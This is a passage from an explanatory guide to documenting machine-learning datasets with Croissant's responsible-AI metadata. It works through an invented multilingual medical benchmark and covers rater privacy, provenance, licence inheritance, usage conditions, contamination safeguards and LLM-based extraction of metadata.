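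The paper also contains enough detail to check the exclusions. Aroyo and colleagues excluded six of 29 Black raters but none of 22 Latine raters. With such small numbers, the difference could be chance, but it still matters because a filter for careless work can also remove people who sincerely hold unusual views. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to tell careless raters from sincere ones.

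*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, includes DICES-990 and groups its raters by country, age, gender and education. This grouping is possible because DICES-990 links each rating to the rater's demographic details, which the totals in a Croissant file would not do.

### Describing raters without identifying them

DICES is useful because it links ratings to raters' personal details, but this link also creates a privacy risk. DICES-350 classifies its 104 raters by two genders, five ethnic groups and three age groups, which makes 30 possible combinations. Each combination has an average of three or four people, or only about two among multiracial raters. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part could sometimes identify that colleague's ratings.

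Aroyo and colleagues took several precautions. Raters signed a consent form, reported their own details and could choose "Prefer not to answer" for any of them. The dataset has rater IDs instead of names. The survey also covered disability and sexual orientation, but they limited DICES-350 to gender, ethnicity and age, and used three age groups instead of the survey's five. They chose fewer categories to simplify recruitment and analysis, but this also made individuals harder to identify.

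The risk is much greater for the invented benchmark, which has only four raters per language. A reader might be able to identify a 61-year-old paediatrician from Bilbao from a hospital's staff page alone. The table below compares ways to publish less detail.

| Option | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use coarser categories | "More than ten years of experience" instead of "23 years" | A category can become too broad to reveal a bias |
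| Give totals for all 12 raters | "Seven women and five men" | Users cannot compare the languages |
| Publish only details likely to affect the labels | "All four trained in Spain" | The team may overlook a detail that matters |
| Separate the ratings from the raters | "Two of three approved this answer" | Users cannot check whether one rater was unusually strict |
| Restrict access to the full table | Researchers accept terms before they see it | Someone has to handle requests, and users may break the terms |

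Coarser categories need care because they can hide biases that users need to know about. For example, replacing "trained in Spain" with "trained in a Spanish-speaking country" would protect the raters slightly better, but it would hide such a bias.

For the invented benchmark, the team should probably publish the country of training for each language, totals for gender and experience, and ratings without IDs. It should also check whether readers can combine the published figures to work out ones it withheld. If the team gave the gender totals for all 12 raters and separately for English and Swahili, anyone could calculate the Spanish total by subtraction. Thanking the clinicians by name in the paper would undo most of these precautions.

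The team needs to decide what it will publish about raters before recruiting them, so that the consent form can describe it exactly. Some raters may refuse, and local rules may forbid publication. FAIR², a set of guidelines for describing datasets that builds on Croissant, recommends filling in the fields for biases and sensitive information but makes annotator demographics optional, to be included only "if appropriate/allowed". That rule is reasonable for personal details, but it is a poor reason to omit the group's country of training.

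### The boilerplate objection

Critics of mandatory ethics sections argue that authors fill them with boilerplate. Some evidence comes from NeurIPS, which in 2020 required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, good and bad. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with only the words "Not applicable". Words for positive effects appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, compared with 3.6 for negative effects. Ashurst and colleagues call this comparison a crude measure. They also cite a survey in which just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021.

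These results do not show that the requirement was useless. NeurIPS had allowed theory papers to opt out, and a quarter did, compared with only 2% of papers on applications. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail in more than 4,000 words. The analysis also provides little evidence about datasets, since only 12 of the papers were mainly about data, competitions or software.

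Later studies suggest that when a statement is mandatory, researchers reliably write one but don't necessarily think carefully about it. *What Limits Us* (2026) examined limitations sections from 16,067 papers at ACL and EMNLP, two major conferences on language technology. After the conferences made the section compulsory, only 95 papers, or 0.6%, lacked one, though this figure doesn't measure the sections' quality. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers often wrote statements without engaging with the ethics of their work. It warns against repeating a conference's guidelines and says long checklists make ethics seem like bureaucracy.

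Researchers and organisers interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of security and privacy conferences, were more divided. One programme chair said of mandatory ethics sections that "it helps and doesn't help at the same time". Interviewees thought the sections encouraged reflection and took little effort, but poor guidance and overly strict enforcement could lead to vague answers. One suggestion was a simple checklist template, the kind of tool questioned in the music study. A checklist is probably harmless as a reminder of what to consider, as long as authors still have to write about their own data.

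Defenders of the RAI fields can reply that NeurIPS has addressed two weaknesses of its 2020 experiment. One was the lack of help for authors; *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as limited. The current prompts are far more specific, and answering them takes more knowledge of the dataset than writing a paragraph about "broader impact" does. For example, authors need to know who the annotators were to say whether they were a homogeneous group.

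The other weakness was that authors had little reason to write a good statement. Ashurst and colleagues found no requirement for statements to be of any particular quality. In its 2026 reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS tells reviewers to check that the RAI entries exist and to judge whether they are adequate. Authors can fix unclear text during the review, but empty or placeholder text may lead to desk rejection (rejection without full review). Reviewers should reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms. Reviewers who are unsure whether a dataset respects privacy and consent can refer it to ethics specialists.

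This is a good reply, but it is not yet proven. NeurIPS announced its decisions for the first papers under these rules only on 24 September 2026. Authors can also treat specific prompts as a template, as some did in 2020 when they closely followed the four bullet points in the official template and went no further. The RAI fields also bring ethical questions together again, although Gebru and colleagues had spread them through the datasheet because product teams tended to avoid them when they were grouped. NeurIPS requires authors to fill in the fields, but they can still answer evasively.

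The hypothetical team can test its own entries by asking whether they would also be true of another medical benchmark. "May contain some cultural or geographic bias" would also be true of another benchmark, so a reviewer could reasonably object to it. Omissions are harder to catch. If the team never mentioned where its Spanish-language raters trained, the reviewer would have no reason to suspect a problem unless they noticed that `prov:wasGeneratedBy` omitted the annotators' locations.

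## Recording sources, licences and conditions of use

Users need to know where a dataset's content came from to judge its quality and learn what they may legally do with it. In the invented medical benchmark, the source differs between the 750 new questions, the 300 adapted ones and the 150 drafted by a language model.

### Provenance with PROV-O

PROV-O, the W3C vocabulary behind two fields in the minimal RAI set, describes the history of data in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a dataset or a single answer. An activity is something that people or software did, such as translating or rating. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. `prov:wasDerivedFrom` links an entity to the earlier entity it came from, `prov:wasGeneratedBy` to the activity that produced it, and `prov:wasAttributedTo` to an agent.

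In Croissant 1.1, creators can attach these properties at four levels.

| Level | Example from MLCommons | Use in the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with deliberately corrupted images | The benchmark, with the dataset that supplied 300 questions |
| File | A table that a web crawl produced in October 2023 | A file of adapted questions |
| Field | A column of labels that a program generated | The column of ratings, with the clinicians as a group |
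| Single value | Each image label, with the person who chose it | Each adapted question, with the original question |

A dataset-level `prov:wasDerivedFrom` with no description would suggest that the whole benchmark came from the source dataset. The team can prevent this by adding one. All the details below are invented.

```json
"rai:hasSyntheticData": true,
"prov:wasDerivedFrom": {
  "@id": "https://example.org/source-dataset",
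  "name": "Invented Source Dataset, version 2.1",
  "license": "https://creativecommons.org/licenses/by-nc/4.0/",
  "description": "We adapted 300 of our 1,200 questions from this dataset."
},
"prov:wasGeneratedBy": [
  {
    "@type": "prov:Activity",
    "name": "Drafting with a language model",
    "description": "The model drafted 150 questions from our list of symptoms. We edited every draft but did not compare the results with human-written questions.",
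    "prov:wasAssociatedWith": [
      { "@type": "prov:SoftwareAgent", "name": "Invented Model 3, May 2026 version" },
      { "@type": "prov:Organization", "name": "Invented Research Team" }
    ]
  }
]
```

`prov:wasAssociatedWith` links an activity to its agents. A full version would list the other activities, such as writing the 750 new questions and rating the reference answers.

NeurIPS asks for at least a stable address for each source dataset. For synthetic data, it encourages authors to name the generator and the starting data, and to explain how they checked the output. A model's drafts can also have a source. If the invented team had pasted questions from the restricted dataset into its prompt, it should list that dataset as a source of the 150 drafts, even if the drafts look nothing like the original questions.

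A user who wants to leave out the adapted questions needs to know which 300 they are. This requires provenance for single values, which Croissant handles with an annotation, a column that describes another column. In the description of the `question` column, the team could add:

```json
"annotation": {
  "@type": "cr:Field",
  "@id": "questions/question/derived_from",
  "dataType": "sc:URL",
  "equivalentProperty": "prov:wasDerivedFrom",
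  "source": {
    "fileObject": { "@id": "questions.csv" },
    "extract": { "column": "derived_from" }
  }
}
```

The `derived_from` column would contain the original question's address in 300 rows and be empty in the others. `equivalentProperty` lets software recognise these addresses as sources rather than, for example, further reading. A second annotation could use `prov:wasAttributedTo` to mark the 150 drafts. The short context block in the earlier example has no entries for `annotation` or `equivalentProperty`, so the team would have to add them, along with the `prov:` and `rai:` prefixes.

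MLCommons illustrates this level with a table that links every label to its annotator's ID, gender and age. The hypothetical team should leave that part out to protect its raters' privacy.

### How a source's licence limits a new dataset

Restrictions on a source usually carry over to anything adapted from it. Many datasets use Creative Commons licences, which combine a few standard clauses.

| Clause in the source's licence | Effect on the adapted questions |
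|---|---|
| Attribution (BY) | The team has to credit the source |
| Non-commercial (NC) | Nobody may use them commercially without permission |
| Share-alike (SA) | The team has to release them under the same terms |
| No derivatives (ND) | The team may not distribute them without permission |

The invented source has a CC BY-NC licence, so the team may adapt and share its questions but can't allow commercial use of them. The restriction doesn't automatically extend to the 900 questions from elsewhere, so the team can choose whether to apply it to those too.

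| Option | What commercial users get | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One non-commercial licence for everything | Nothing | Restricts 900 questions unnecessarily |
| Two files with separate licences | 900 questions | Commercial and academic users may report scores on different sets |
| Leave out the adapted questions | 900 questions | Everyone loses the other 300 |
| Ask the source's creators for permission | All 1,200, if they agree | Takes time, and they may refuse |

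Asking takes little effort, so the team should do that first. If the answer is no, two files would probably be best for users, because each can have its own `license` line. Croissant allows several values for `license` in one file, but a list at the top would not show which licence covers which questions.

Splitting the release can change what an average score means. Suppose that 200 of the 300 adapted questions are in English and 50 each are in Spanish and Swahili. The unrestricted file would contain 200 English questions and 350 in each of the other languages, so English would count for less than a quarter of the average instead of a third. The team should ask everyone to report a separate score for each language on the 900 unrestricted questions, and make reporting on the full set optional.

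What counts as commercial use may also be unclear. A company that tests its own chatbot isn't selling the questions, but the test helps it sell the chatbot. The team can't settle this by itself for the adapted questions, because permission has to come from the source's creators.

The model provider's terms might also place conditions on the 150 drafts. For example, when Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined OpenAI's terms in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, those terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. They point out that such terms are a contract rather than a licence, and that people disagree about whether the terms bind someone who only downloads the output. The invented team should check its provider's terms and link to them in the documentation.

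Real projects have handled mixed sources in different ways. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch-first collection of training text, leaves out all non-commercial, share-alike and no-derivatives material so that companies can use the whole collection. *Messier* (2026), which combines results from many agent benchmarks, keeps each benchmark's original licence and applies the MIT licence only to its own additions. Where a source's terms are unclear, *Messier* includes only identifiers or pass/fail results and refers users to the source for the tasks. The invented team could similarly publish its edits and point to the original questions, but users would then have to assemble the 300 questions themselves.

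A release can also inherit restrictions from several sources. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined Central Kurdish speech models and their data. The models inherited a non-commercial restriction from the pretrained model they were built on, even though that model's code had a permissive licence. They also inherited a no-derivatives restriction from the audiobooks used for training. Neither the model card nor the dataset card mentioned this. The study recommends adding a short note to the dataset card that explains which of the listed uses the licence permits. Such a note would also be useful for the invented benchmark, since "comparing chatbots" is a recommended use, but a company might not be allowed to use all 1,200 questions for it.

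### Missing and incorrect licences

Mahari and colleagues traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning language models and compared their findings with the licence labels on three sites.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence specified | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Label matched the auditors' category | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Label too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |

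The auditors checked papers, repositories and the creators' own pages, which reduced the share of datasets without a licence to about 30%. Many of the missing licences therefore existed but were not listed on the site where people download the data. The auditors attribute many of the incorrect labels to contributors who mistook a code licence for a data licence.

The figures for overly permissive labels need some care because they include restricted datasets that had no label. It is more useful to check how often labels that permit commercial use are correct. Of the 462 such labels on Hugging Face, the auditors counted 176 that were correct, 122 on datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, and 164 on datasets for which they could find no licence. Some of the 122 may be debatable because Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence. They also excluded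 datasets related to common benchmarks, so the audit provides little evidence about evaluation data.

*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) examines data closer to the invented case, because competition data exists to compare systems. The researchers judged the licensing or access conditions to be uncertain or borderline for 43% of competition tasks. Examples included licences written for software and no-derivatives clauses on data that people would want to build on.

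Three newer audits, all led by James Jewitt at Queen's University in Canada, followed licences from datasets to models and then to applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that developers retained only 20.7% of non-commercial dataset licences when they trained models on the datasets. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 complete chains and found that 62.3% included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. Where all three had a declared licence, permissive licences were retained through to the application in 95.1% of cases, but no category of licence with stronger obligations was retained in more than 7%. For example, none of the 89 models downstream of wukong100m, an image dataset that prohibits commercial use and derivatives, carried the restriction forward.

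These percentages do not measure how often developers broke the law, because it is unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, and a different licence on the model may be legitimate. The chains also include only models whose developers declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and a few popular datasets account for much of the total. Still, a permissive licence at the end of a chain is weak evidence that all the earlier licences were permissive.

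A dataset with the correct licence label may still lack the documents that the licence requires. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three permissive software licences, such as MIT. These licences require people who redistribute the work to include the licence text and copyright notice, but 96.5% of the datasets lacked the full text. Only 2.3% had both, compared with 74.2% of the applications checked. The researchers, who are not lawyers, argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence. The audit excluded Creative Commons licences, which work differently. The remedy is to add a licence file to the dataset, which takes a few minutes.

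The auditors disagree about what a missing licence means. Mahari and colleagues argue that people can often treat data without a licence as available for commercial use because its creators imposed no conditions, though this depends on the country and on how much risk the user accepts. *Don't Trust the Label* takes the stricter view that copyright reserves all rights to the creators by default. This view is safer for a team that wants to republish someone else's questions, since the team would be distributing copies rather than just using them.

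### Machine-readable conditions

A program can't easily tell from a licence's URL whether a hospital may use a dataset. Croissant 1.1 therefore lets creators describe conditions of use in `usageInfo`, a schema.org property that they can attach to all or part of a dataset.

For simple conditions, MLCommons recommends DUO, a vocabulary common in health research. Each DUO term has a code and a fixed meaning. For example, `DUO_0000042` stands for general research use, and a program can search for that code without interpreting prose.

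For more complex conditions, MLCommons recommends ODRL, a W3C standard for describing permissions and restrictions. An ODRL permission names an action and can add constraints. Each constraint compares two things: a left operand (such as the purpose of the use), an operator (such as "equals") and a right operand (such as "non-commercial"). For the invented benchmark, the team could add this to the description of the file with the adapted questions:

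```json
"usageInfo": {
  "@type": ["CreativeWork", "odrl:Offer"],
  "name": "Non-commercial use only",
  "odrl:permission": {
    "@type": "odrl:Permission",
    "odrl:action": { "@id": "odrl:use" },
    "odrl:constraint": {
      "@type": "odrl:Constraint",
      "odrl:leftOperand": { "@id": "odrl:purpose" },
      "odrl:operator": { "@id": "odrl:eq" },
      "odrl:rightOperand": { "@id": "duo:0000018" }
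    }
  }
}
```

`duo:0000018` is the DUO term for non-commercial use. As with PROV-O, the context block needs an entry for each new prefix.

The specification's example of combining DUO and ODRL has two mistakes that anyone copying it should correct. The text describes the permission as general research use for non-commercial purposes, but the action in the code is `duo:0000006`, which the example labels "Health or Medical or Biomedical Use". A linguist who read the text would think the dataset was available for a study of translation, but a program that read the code could deny access. The non-commercial constraint also lacks a left operand, so anyone writing a program to interpret it would have to guess what must equal "non-commercial".

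None of the specification's examples covers "evaluation only", the condition that matters most to many benchmark creators. The invented team would have to put it in the terms of use and in `rai:dataLimitations`, where people can read it but software can't reliably act on it.

### Why a stated condition does not enforce itself

A Croissant file can describe conditions of use but cannot enforce them. Someone who has the address of `questions.csv` can download it without opening the Croissant file, and a copy on another website may have no metadata. Even a program that reads `usageInfo` has to rely on the user to be honest about the purpose. *Don't Trust the Label* advises people who own the rights to data that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". Developers may or may not respect such terms voluntarily.

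Software could still check conditions before it released or processed data, but Chernov (2026), in *A Policy Profile for Croissant*, identifies five things that Croissant 1.1 leaves undefined:

- how to decide whether a request meets a condition
- how much computation a check may require
- what to do about a condition that the software doesn't understand
- what record to keep of the decision
- how to combine the dataset's conditions with rules about the person or program making the request

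The third gap is probably the most serious. Two programs can both follow the specification and reach opposite decisions if one refuses a request when it meets an unfamiliar condition and the other ignores the condition. ODRL fills part of this gap by requiring software to stop if it doesn't recognise a policy's profile (a named set of extra terms), but it lets developers decide how to evaluate conditions.

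Chernov proposes an addition to Croissant with only five operators. `min` and `max` set numerical limits, `in` requires a value from a list, `equals` requires an exact match, and `present` checks whether a value exists. The dataset lists the allowed actions, the conditions for each, and its own state, such as "passed quality control". Software called a gate compares a request with these conditions and records what it checked. If the gate can't evaluate something, it refuses the request.

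Suppose the invented team set the gate to allow the action "evaluate" only if `purpose` was in the list "research, teaching" and `acceptedTerms` was true. The gate would refuse a request that gave the purpose "product testing" or no purpose at all. If the team later withdrew the benchmark, it could change the dataset's state, and the gate would then refuse every new request, even one that met both conditions.

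Chernov first tested the proposal on three dataset descriptions that had already controlled a real bioinformatics pipeline. After he rewrote them in the new format, the gate made the same decisions. Reading the new format added about 12 microseconds to a decision that took 119. He then generated 22 valid policies and 13 faulty ones. He tested the valid policies in the gate's original format, in his own terms, and in ODRL inside `usageInfo`, with 184 requests for each version. All 552 decision records matched. The gate refused every request under the faulty policies.

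Writing these tests also exposed errors that a dataset's creators could easily have missed. In an earlier version, a policy that required the value "illumina" but omitted the list brackets also accepted "illu", because the software accepted any part of the required text. Another error let the number 1 pass as "true". Chernov fixed both. He also found that Croissant's standard context block turns the addresses under `conformsTo` into plain text, so software that processes the file as linked data can't follow them. MLCommons had not responded to his report by 16 September 2026.

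The results show that a small set of conditions can accompany a dataset and lead to consistent decisions, but not that those decisions are right, because the same gate made all of them. Three real descriptions are also a small sample, and the generated policies provide no evidence about what creators would write. The proposal has no way to check identity, so an employee testing a commercial product could enter "research" and pass. The gate also protects data only where someone has installed it, so once a user has downloaded the 1,200 questions to a laptop, nothing in the file can stop them from training a model on the questions.

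### Keeping test data out of training

Since metadata can't keep test questions out of training data, dataset creators also use other methods. Each makes the dataset a little less open or requires some cooperation from developers.

| Method | What it can prevent | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-only terms | Training by developers who read and respect them | Low, unless the terms also prohibit adaptations |
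| Canary string | Accidental training by developers who filter for it | Almost none |
| Encrypted file with a public password | Automatic collection of readable questions | An extra step, and ordinary tools cannot load the data |
| Gated access | Anonymous downloads and most automatic collection | Users have to identify themselves or accept terms, and some cannot get access |
| Withheld answers | Training on the creators' answers | Users cannot inspect the answers or calculate their own scores |

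Labelling the splits correctly is the simplest precaution, and the table omits it because it has no drawbacks. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the model's developers accidentally trained it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA's only split has Hugging Face's default name, "train". The developers' software selected data by split name, so it included the whole test. They now check each dataset against its original publication and search their training data for passages from the tests they use.

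*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that dataset creators encrypt test data in a password-protected archive and publish the password beside it. Anyone can open the archive, but a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, gets only scrambled text. Compression without a password is not enough because some crawlers unpack archives. The creators also need to keep the questions out of the hosting platform's preview.

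Jacovi and colleagues recommend a no-derivatives licence to discourage people from republishing the data without encryption, though they doubt that it could always be enforced. This licence would have a considerable drawback for the invented benchmark, because a team in Mexico could not publish a version with local emergency numbers without asking first. The alternative they suggest, a term that prohibits training and requires encrypted copies, would suit this benchmark better.

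Encryption also works against one of Croissant's main purposes, which is to let standard tools load a dataset. The format has no field for a password, so these tools could download the archive but not load the questions. The team could keep the 100 development questions in plain text so that people and software could at least see what the data looks like.

A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that creators put in a dataset. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, the benchmark BIG-bench pioneered the method in 2022, and many later benchmarks included BIG-bench's string. A filter for that string therefore catches those benchmarks too.

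The string can also help to detect a leak, since a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026) checks a model's output for exact copies and then for near copies, in case the model changes or drops a character. The same string is in its public repository and in every question of an unpublished test set. According to the paper, if a model reproduces the string and its developers never had access to the repository, the unpublished questions must have leaked. But it is hard to show that developers never collected a public page, and the string also appears in the paper. Using separate strings for the public and private questions would make the result easier to interpret.

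A canary only works if it stays with the questions and developers look for it. BIG-bench included one, but Jacovi and colleagues note that OpenAI found the benchmark too contaminated to use when evaluating GPT-4. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that canaries are not widely used and that four popular benchmarks, including MMLU, have none. It also suggests withholding a random portion of the questions from the start. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the withheld ones, it has probably seen the published ones. Unlike a canary, this method doesn't depend on developers' cooperation, but it leaves fewer questions to publish.

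Creators can gate access to a dataset on a platform such as Hugging Face by requiring visitors to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading anything. This blocks crawlers and gives the creators a list of people to contact about errors, but it doesn't stop someone who has access from posting a copy elsewhere. In the study of medical imaging competitions, 38% of datasets required registration, 20% required the organisers' approval, and 9% had other limits, such as excluding people from certain countries. For the invented benchmark, manual approval could delay a small clinic in Kenya more than a large AI company. Automatic approval after accepting the terms would be fairer, but it would screen out almost nobody.

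Dataset creators can publish the questions, withhold the answers and score submissions themselves. Jacovi and colleagues consider this costly to maintain, particularly if people have to judge the replies, as they might for medical advice. Researchers may also avoid submitting. For five randomly chosen leaderboards, Jacovi and colleagues found an average of 4.2 models per leaderboard whose developers cited the dataset but reported results on the development questions instead. Developers can also write their own answers to the published questions and train models on them.

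In the invented case, withholding the answers would hide the benchmark's main weakness. A Mexican clinician could not see that a reference answer recommends calling 112, and a hospital would have to trust scores it could not check.

The invented team would probably do best to publish the development questions openly, encrypt the test questions with a public password, put a canary in both, and include terms that prohibit training on them. This would prevent most accidental training without excluding anyone. A team that expected deliberate cheating would need to keep some questions private. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, gives full marks for such practical steps and doesn't require a guarantee that no model has seen the data.

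Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that keeping the test questions private prevents only one, direct exposure to the test itself. A model may still have trained on the source material for a question, on text about later events that reveal the answer, or on so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern. It may also find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

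As with other test settings, only the person running a test can report whether the model had web access. Angulo and colleagues therefore propose a short form to accompany each published score, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. The form needs more work. When two outsiders used the team's categories to assess 29 documents, their agreement on individual items ranged from 0 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. They mostly disagreed about when a category applied, so clearer instructions might help.

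Testing a chatbot also sends the questions to its provider. If the provider uses them for training, the first test can make later tests unreliable, even if the team has never published the file. Jacovi and colleagues recommend refusing to test models whose providers offer no way to keep the data out of training. Following this advice could leave the invented benchmark without a safety score for a chatbot that patients already use.

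## Drafting metadata with software and language models

Software can fill in any part of a Croissant file that can be read or calculated from the data files, and a language model can extract more from a paper or datasheet. But neither can supply facts that the creators have never written down.

### What software can infer from the files

The table applies this to the invented medical benchmark.

| Information | Can software get it from the files? |
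|---|---|
| File names, sizes and checksums | Yes |
| Column names and number of rows | Yes |
| Type of content in each column | Usually, from the values |
| Which rating belongs to which question | Not reliably |
| Which questions a language model drafted | Only if a column gives each question's origin |
| Why the team made the benchmark | No |
| Whether the raters consented to publication | No |
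| Where the Spanish-language raters trained | No |

Hosting platforms generate the simpler metadata automatically. According to Hugging Face's *Get Croissant metadata*, the platform creates a Croissant file for every dataset that it can convert to Parquet, a format for storing tables. The guide's example is the file for DuoRC, a set of questions about film plots. It contains the dataset's name, licence and creator, and the types of six columns, but no RAI entries. Each column's description only repeats its name, as in "Column 'plot' from the Hugging Face parquet file." The file also omits the column of answers and records the omission only in a free-text note, so a program that relied on the column descriptions would load the questions without their answers.

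### Generating metadata without uploading the data

Platforms generate these files only after someone uploads the data, which hospitals and companies often can't do for legal reasons. For such cases, Al Attrach and colleagues built Croissant Baker, a free program that runs on the creators' own computer. It finds every file in a folder, calculates each file's size and checksum, and chooses a reader for its format. The reader extracts the structure, such as column names and types, or the dimensions of a medical scan. The program then assembles and validates the Croissant file. Creators type in the description, licence and their own names, because the program cannot safely infer these. NeurIPS suggests the tool to authors who want to generate their metadata locally, but notes that it is still an alpha version.

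Al Attrach and colleagues tested the program on more than 140 datasets. The largest, a version of the hospital database MIMIC-IV with 886 million rows, took 32 seconds on a laptop. They estimated that writing a file by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes per dataset.

The evaluation measured accuracy by comparing the program's output with existing descriptions. For 55 datasets from Open Targets, a genomics project that writes its own Croissant metadata, the program found all 819 column names and matched 798 column types (97.4%). It also produced valid files for 24 of 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025 papers, and stopped with an error message on the other because it could not read the format. In these files, 97.9% of the column types matched those in the dataset authors' files. The 97.9% figure is weaker evidence because it covers only the 235 columns that appeared in both files, and because all 25 datasets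 were on Hugging Face, whose software had probably generated many of the authors' files.

Some mistakes are unavoidable when a program has only the data to work from. In a sample of health records from ten patients, one column happened to contain only whole numbers, so Croissant Baker labelled it as an integer column, although the official standard allows decimals. The program also doesn't infer links between tables, so the invented team would itself have to link its 3,600 ratings to the questions.

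Croissant Baker can add RAI fields, but it only copies what creators enter. Croissant Baker's *RAI Metadata* explains that creators can enter values in the command itself or in a separate settings file. Authors who plan to submit to NeurIPS should check the synthetic data field, because the program writes the settings file's entry as `cb:hasSyntheticData` instead of the `rai:hasSyntheticData` that NeurIPS requires. If they add the NeurIPS version first and then run the program's `rai-apply` command, the command renames the field, so it is safer to use the NeurIPS editor last.

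An earlier release read this entry as true if the creator put the word "false" in quotation marks, so it wrongly declared that the dataset contained synthetic data. The current release stops with an error instead.

### Extracting metadata from papers

Language models can work with prose, so they are better suited to the RAI fields. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) tested two models on 12 papers about scientific datasets. GPT-3.5 was correct 81% of the time and Flan-UL2 69%. But GPT-3.5 was right about the dataset's licence for only one of the 12 papers, partly because the models confused it with the paper's licence.

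Other projects have generated whole documents for people to read. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) introduced a system that writes cards describing datasets and AI models, and *MetaGAI* (2026) provides a larger benchmark for testing such systems.

CroissantMiner, which Arda and colleagues released in 2026, is a tool for drafting Croissant metadata from papers and a benchmark for this task. The benchmark covers 602 papers, mostly about popular datasets on Hugging Face, and 30 fields (ten core fields and the 20 RAI properties). Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted entries for every paper. Twenty-two annotators checked the drafts for 102 of the papers and judged them fully correct in 83.4% of 9,595 ratings. The most common faults were incomplete entries (43.0% of faults) and information that belonged in another field (19.5%). Only 9.7% of the faults were made-up content.

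Arda and colleagues then tested 24 systems on 88 of the checked papers. Eleven of the systems were language models that read the whole paper and filled in all 30 fields in one pass. A perfect score is 1.

| Model, one pass | Core fields | RAI fields | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.709 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.653 | 0.671 | 0.665 |
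| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.698 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.675 | 0.599 | 0.625 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.615 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.561 | 0.614 | 0.596 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.617 | 0.555 | 0.575 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.616 | 0.482 | 0.527 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.506 | 0.334 | 0.391 |

A score of 0.709 does not mean that 71% of the entries were right, because most core fields needed an exact match, partly correct RAI entries got half marks, and entries that a system rightly left empty did not count. Another language model graded the RAI entries. In a check of 200 of them, including many difficult ones, it agreed with human graders on 71.5% and was usually too lenient on the rest. Newer models than the ones tested are already available and may do better.

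The other 13 systems split the work into several steps. Twelve of them combined one of four designs with one of three models.

| Design | How it works | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Documented RAI entries left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | Fills in every field at once | 0.709 | 0.665 | 0.590 | 2.4% |
| ReAct | Decides at each step what to look up | 0.652 | 0.631 | 0.582 | 13.4% |
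| Parallel Specialists | Handles five groups of fields separately | 0.647 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 10.9% |
| Triage + Critique | Predicts which fields the paper covers, then checks the answers | 0.624 | 0.557 | 0.436 | 14.8% |
| Locator-Extractor | Selects passages and reads only those | 0.566 | 0.502 | 0.448 | 12.9% |

The remaining system, a Locator-Extractor that combined two models, scored 0.478. A single pass did better than every multi-step design on all three models and was generally cheaper. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single pass cost about 13 cents per paper, compared with 73 cents for Parallel Specialists.

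The multi-step systems often left a field empty even when the paper contained the information. For the question set MMLU, for example, the part of Parallel Specialists responsible for annotator demographics returned nothing. Other parts had found that the annotators were graduate and undergraduate students, but recorded this under data collection and the annotation protocol.

### Which fields are hardest

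Arda and colleagues conclude that the long RAI fields are the hardest because the relevant facts are often scattered across a paper. The overall scores only partly support this. All 13 multi-step systems scored lower on RAI fields than on core fields, but five of the 11 one-pass models scored higher on them. The two types of field were also graded differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

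A test of four Qwen3 models of different sizes gives clearer evidence. The RAI score rose from 0.272 for the smallest model to 0.484 for the largest, while the core score rose only from 0.586 to 0.615. The RAI fields therefore seem to require a more capable model. They were also harder for people, since the annotators agreed least about several of the fields that need interpretation.

The RAI fields also differ from each other. CroissantMiner covers five of the eight fields in the minimal RAI set.

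| Field | Checked papers that document it | Score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| `rai:dataUseCases` | 100% | 0.98 |
| `rai:dataLimitations` | 95% | 0.87 |
| `rai:dataSocialImpact` | 66% | 0.70 |
| `rai:dataBiases` | 74% | 0.66 |
| `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | 30% | 0.53 |
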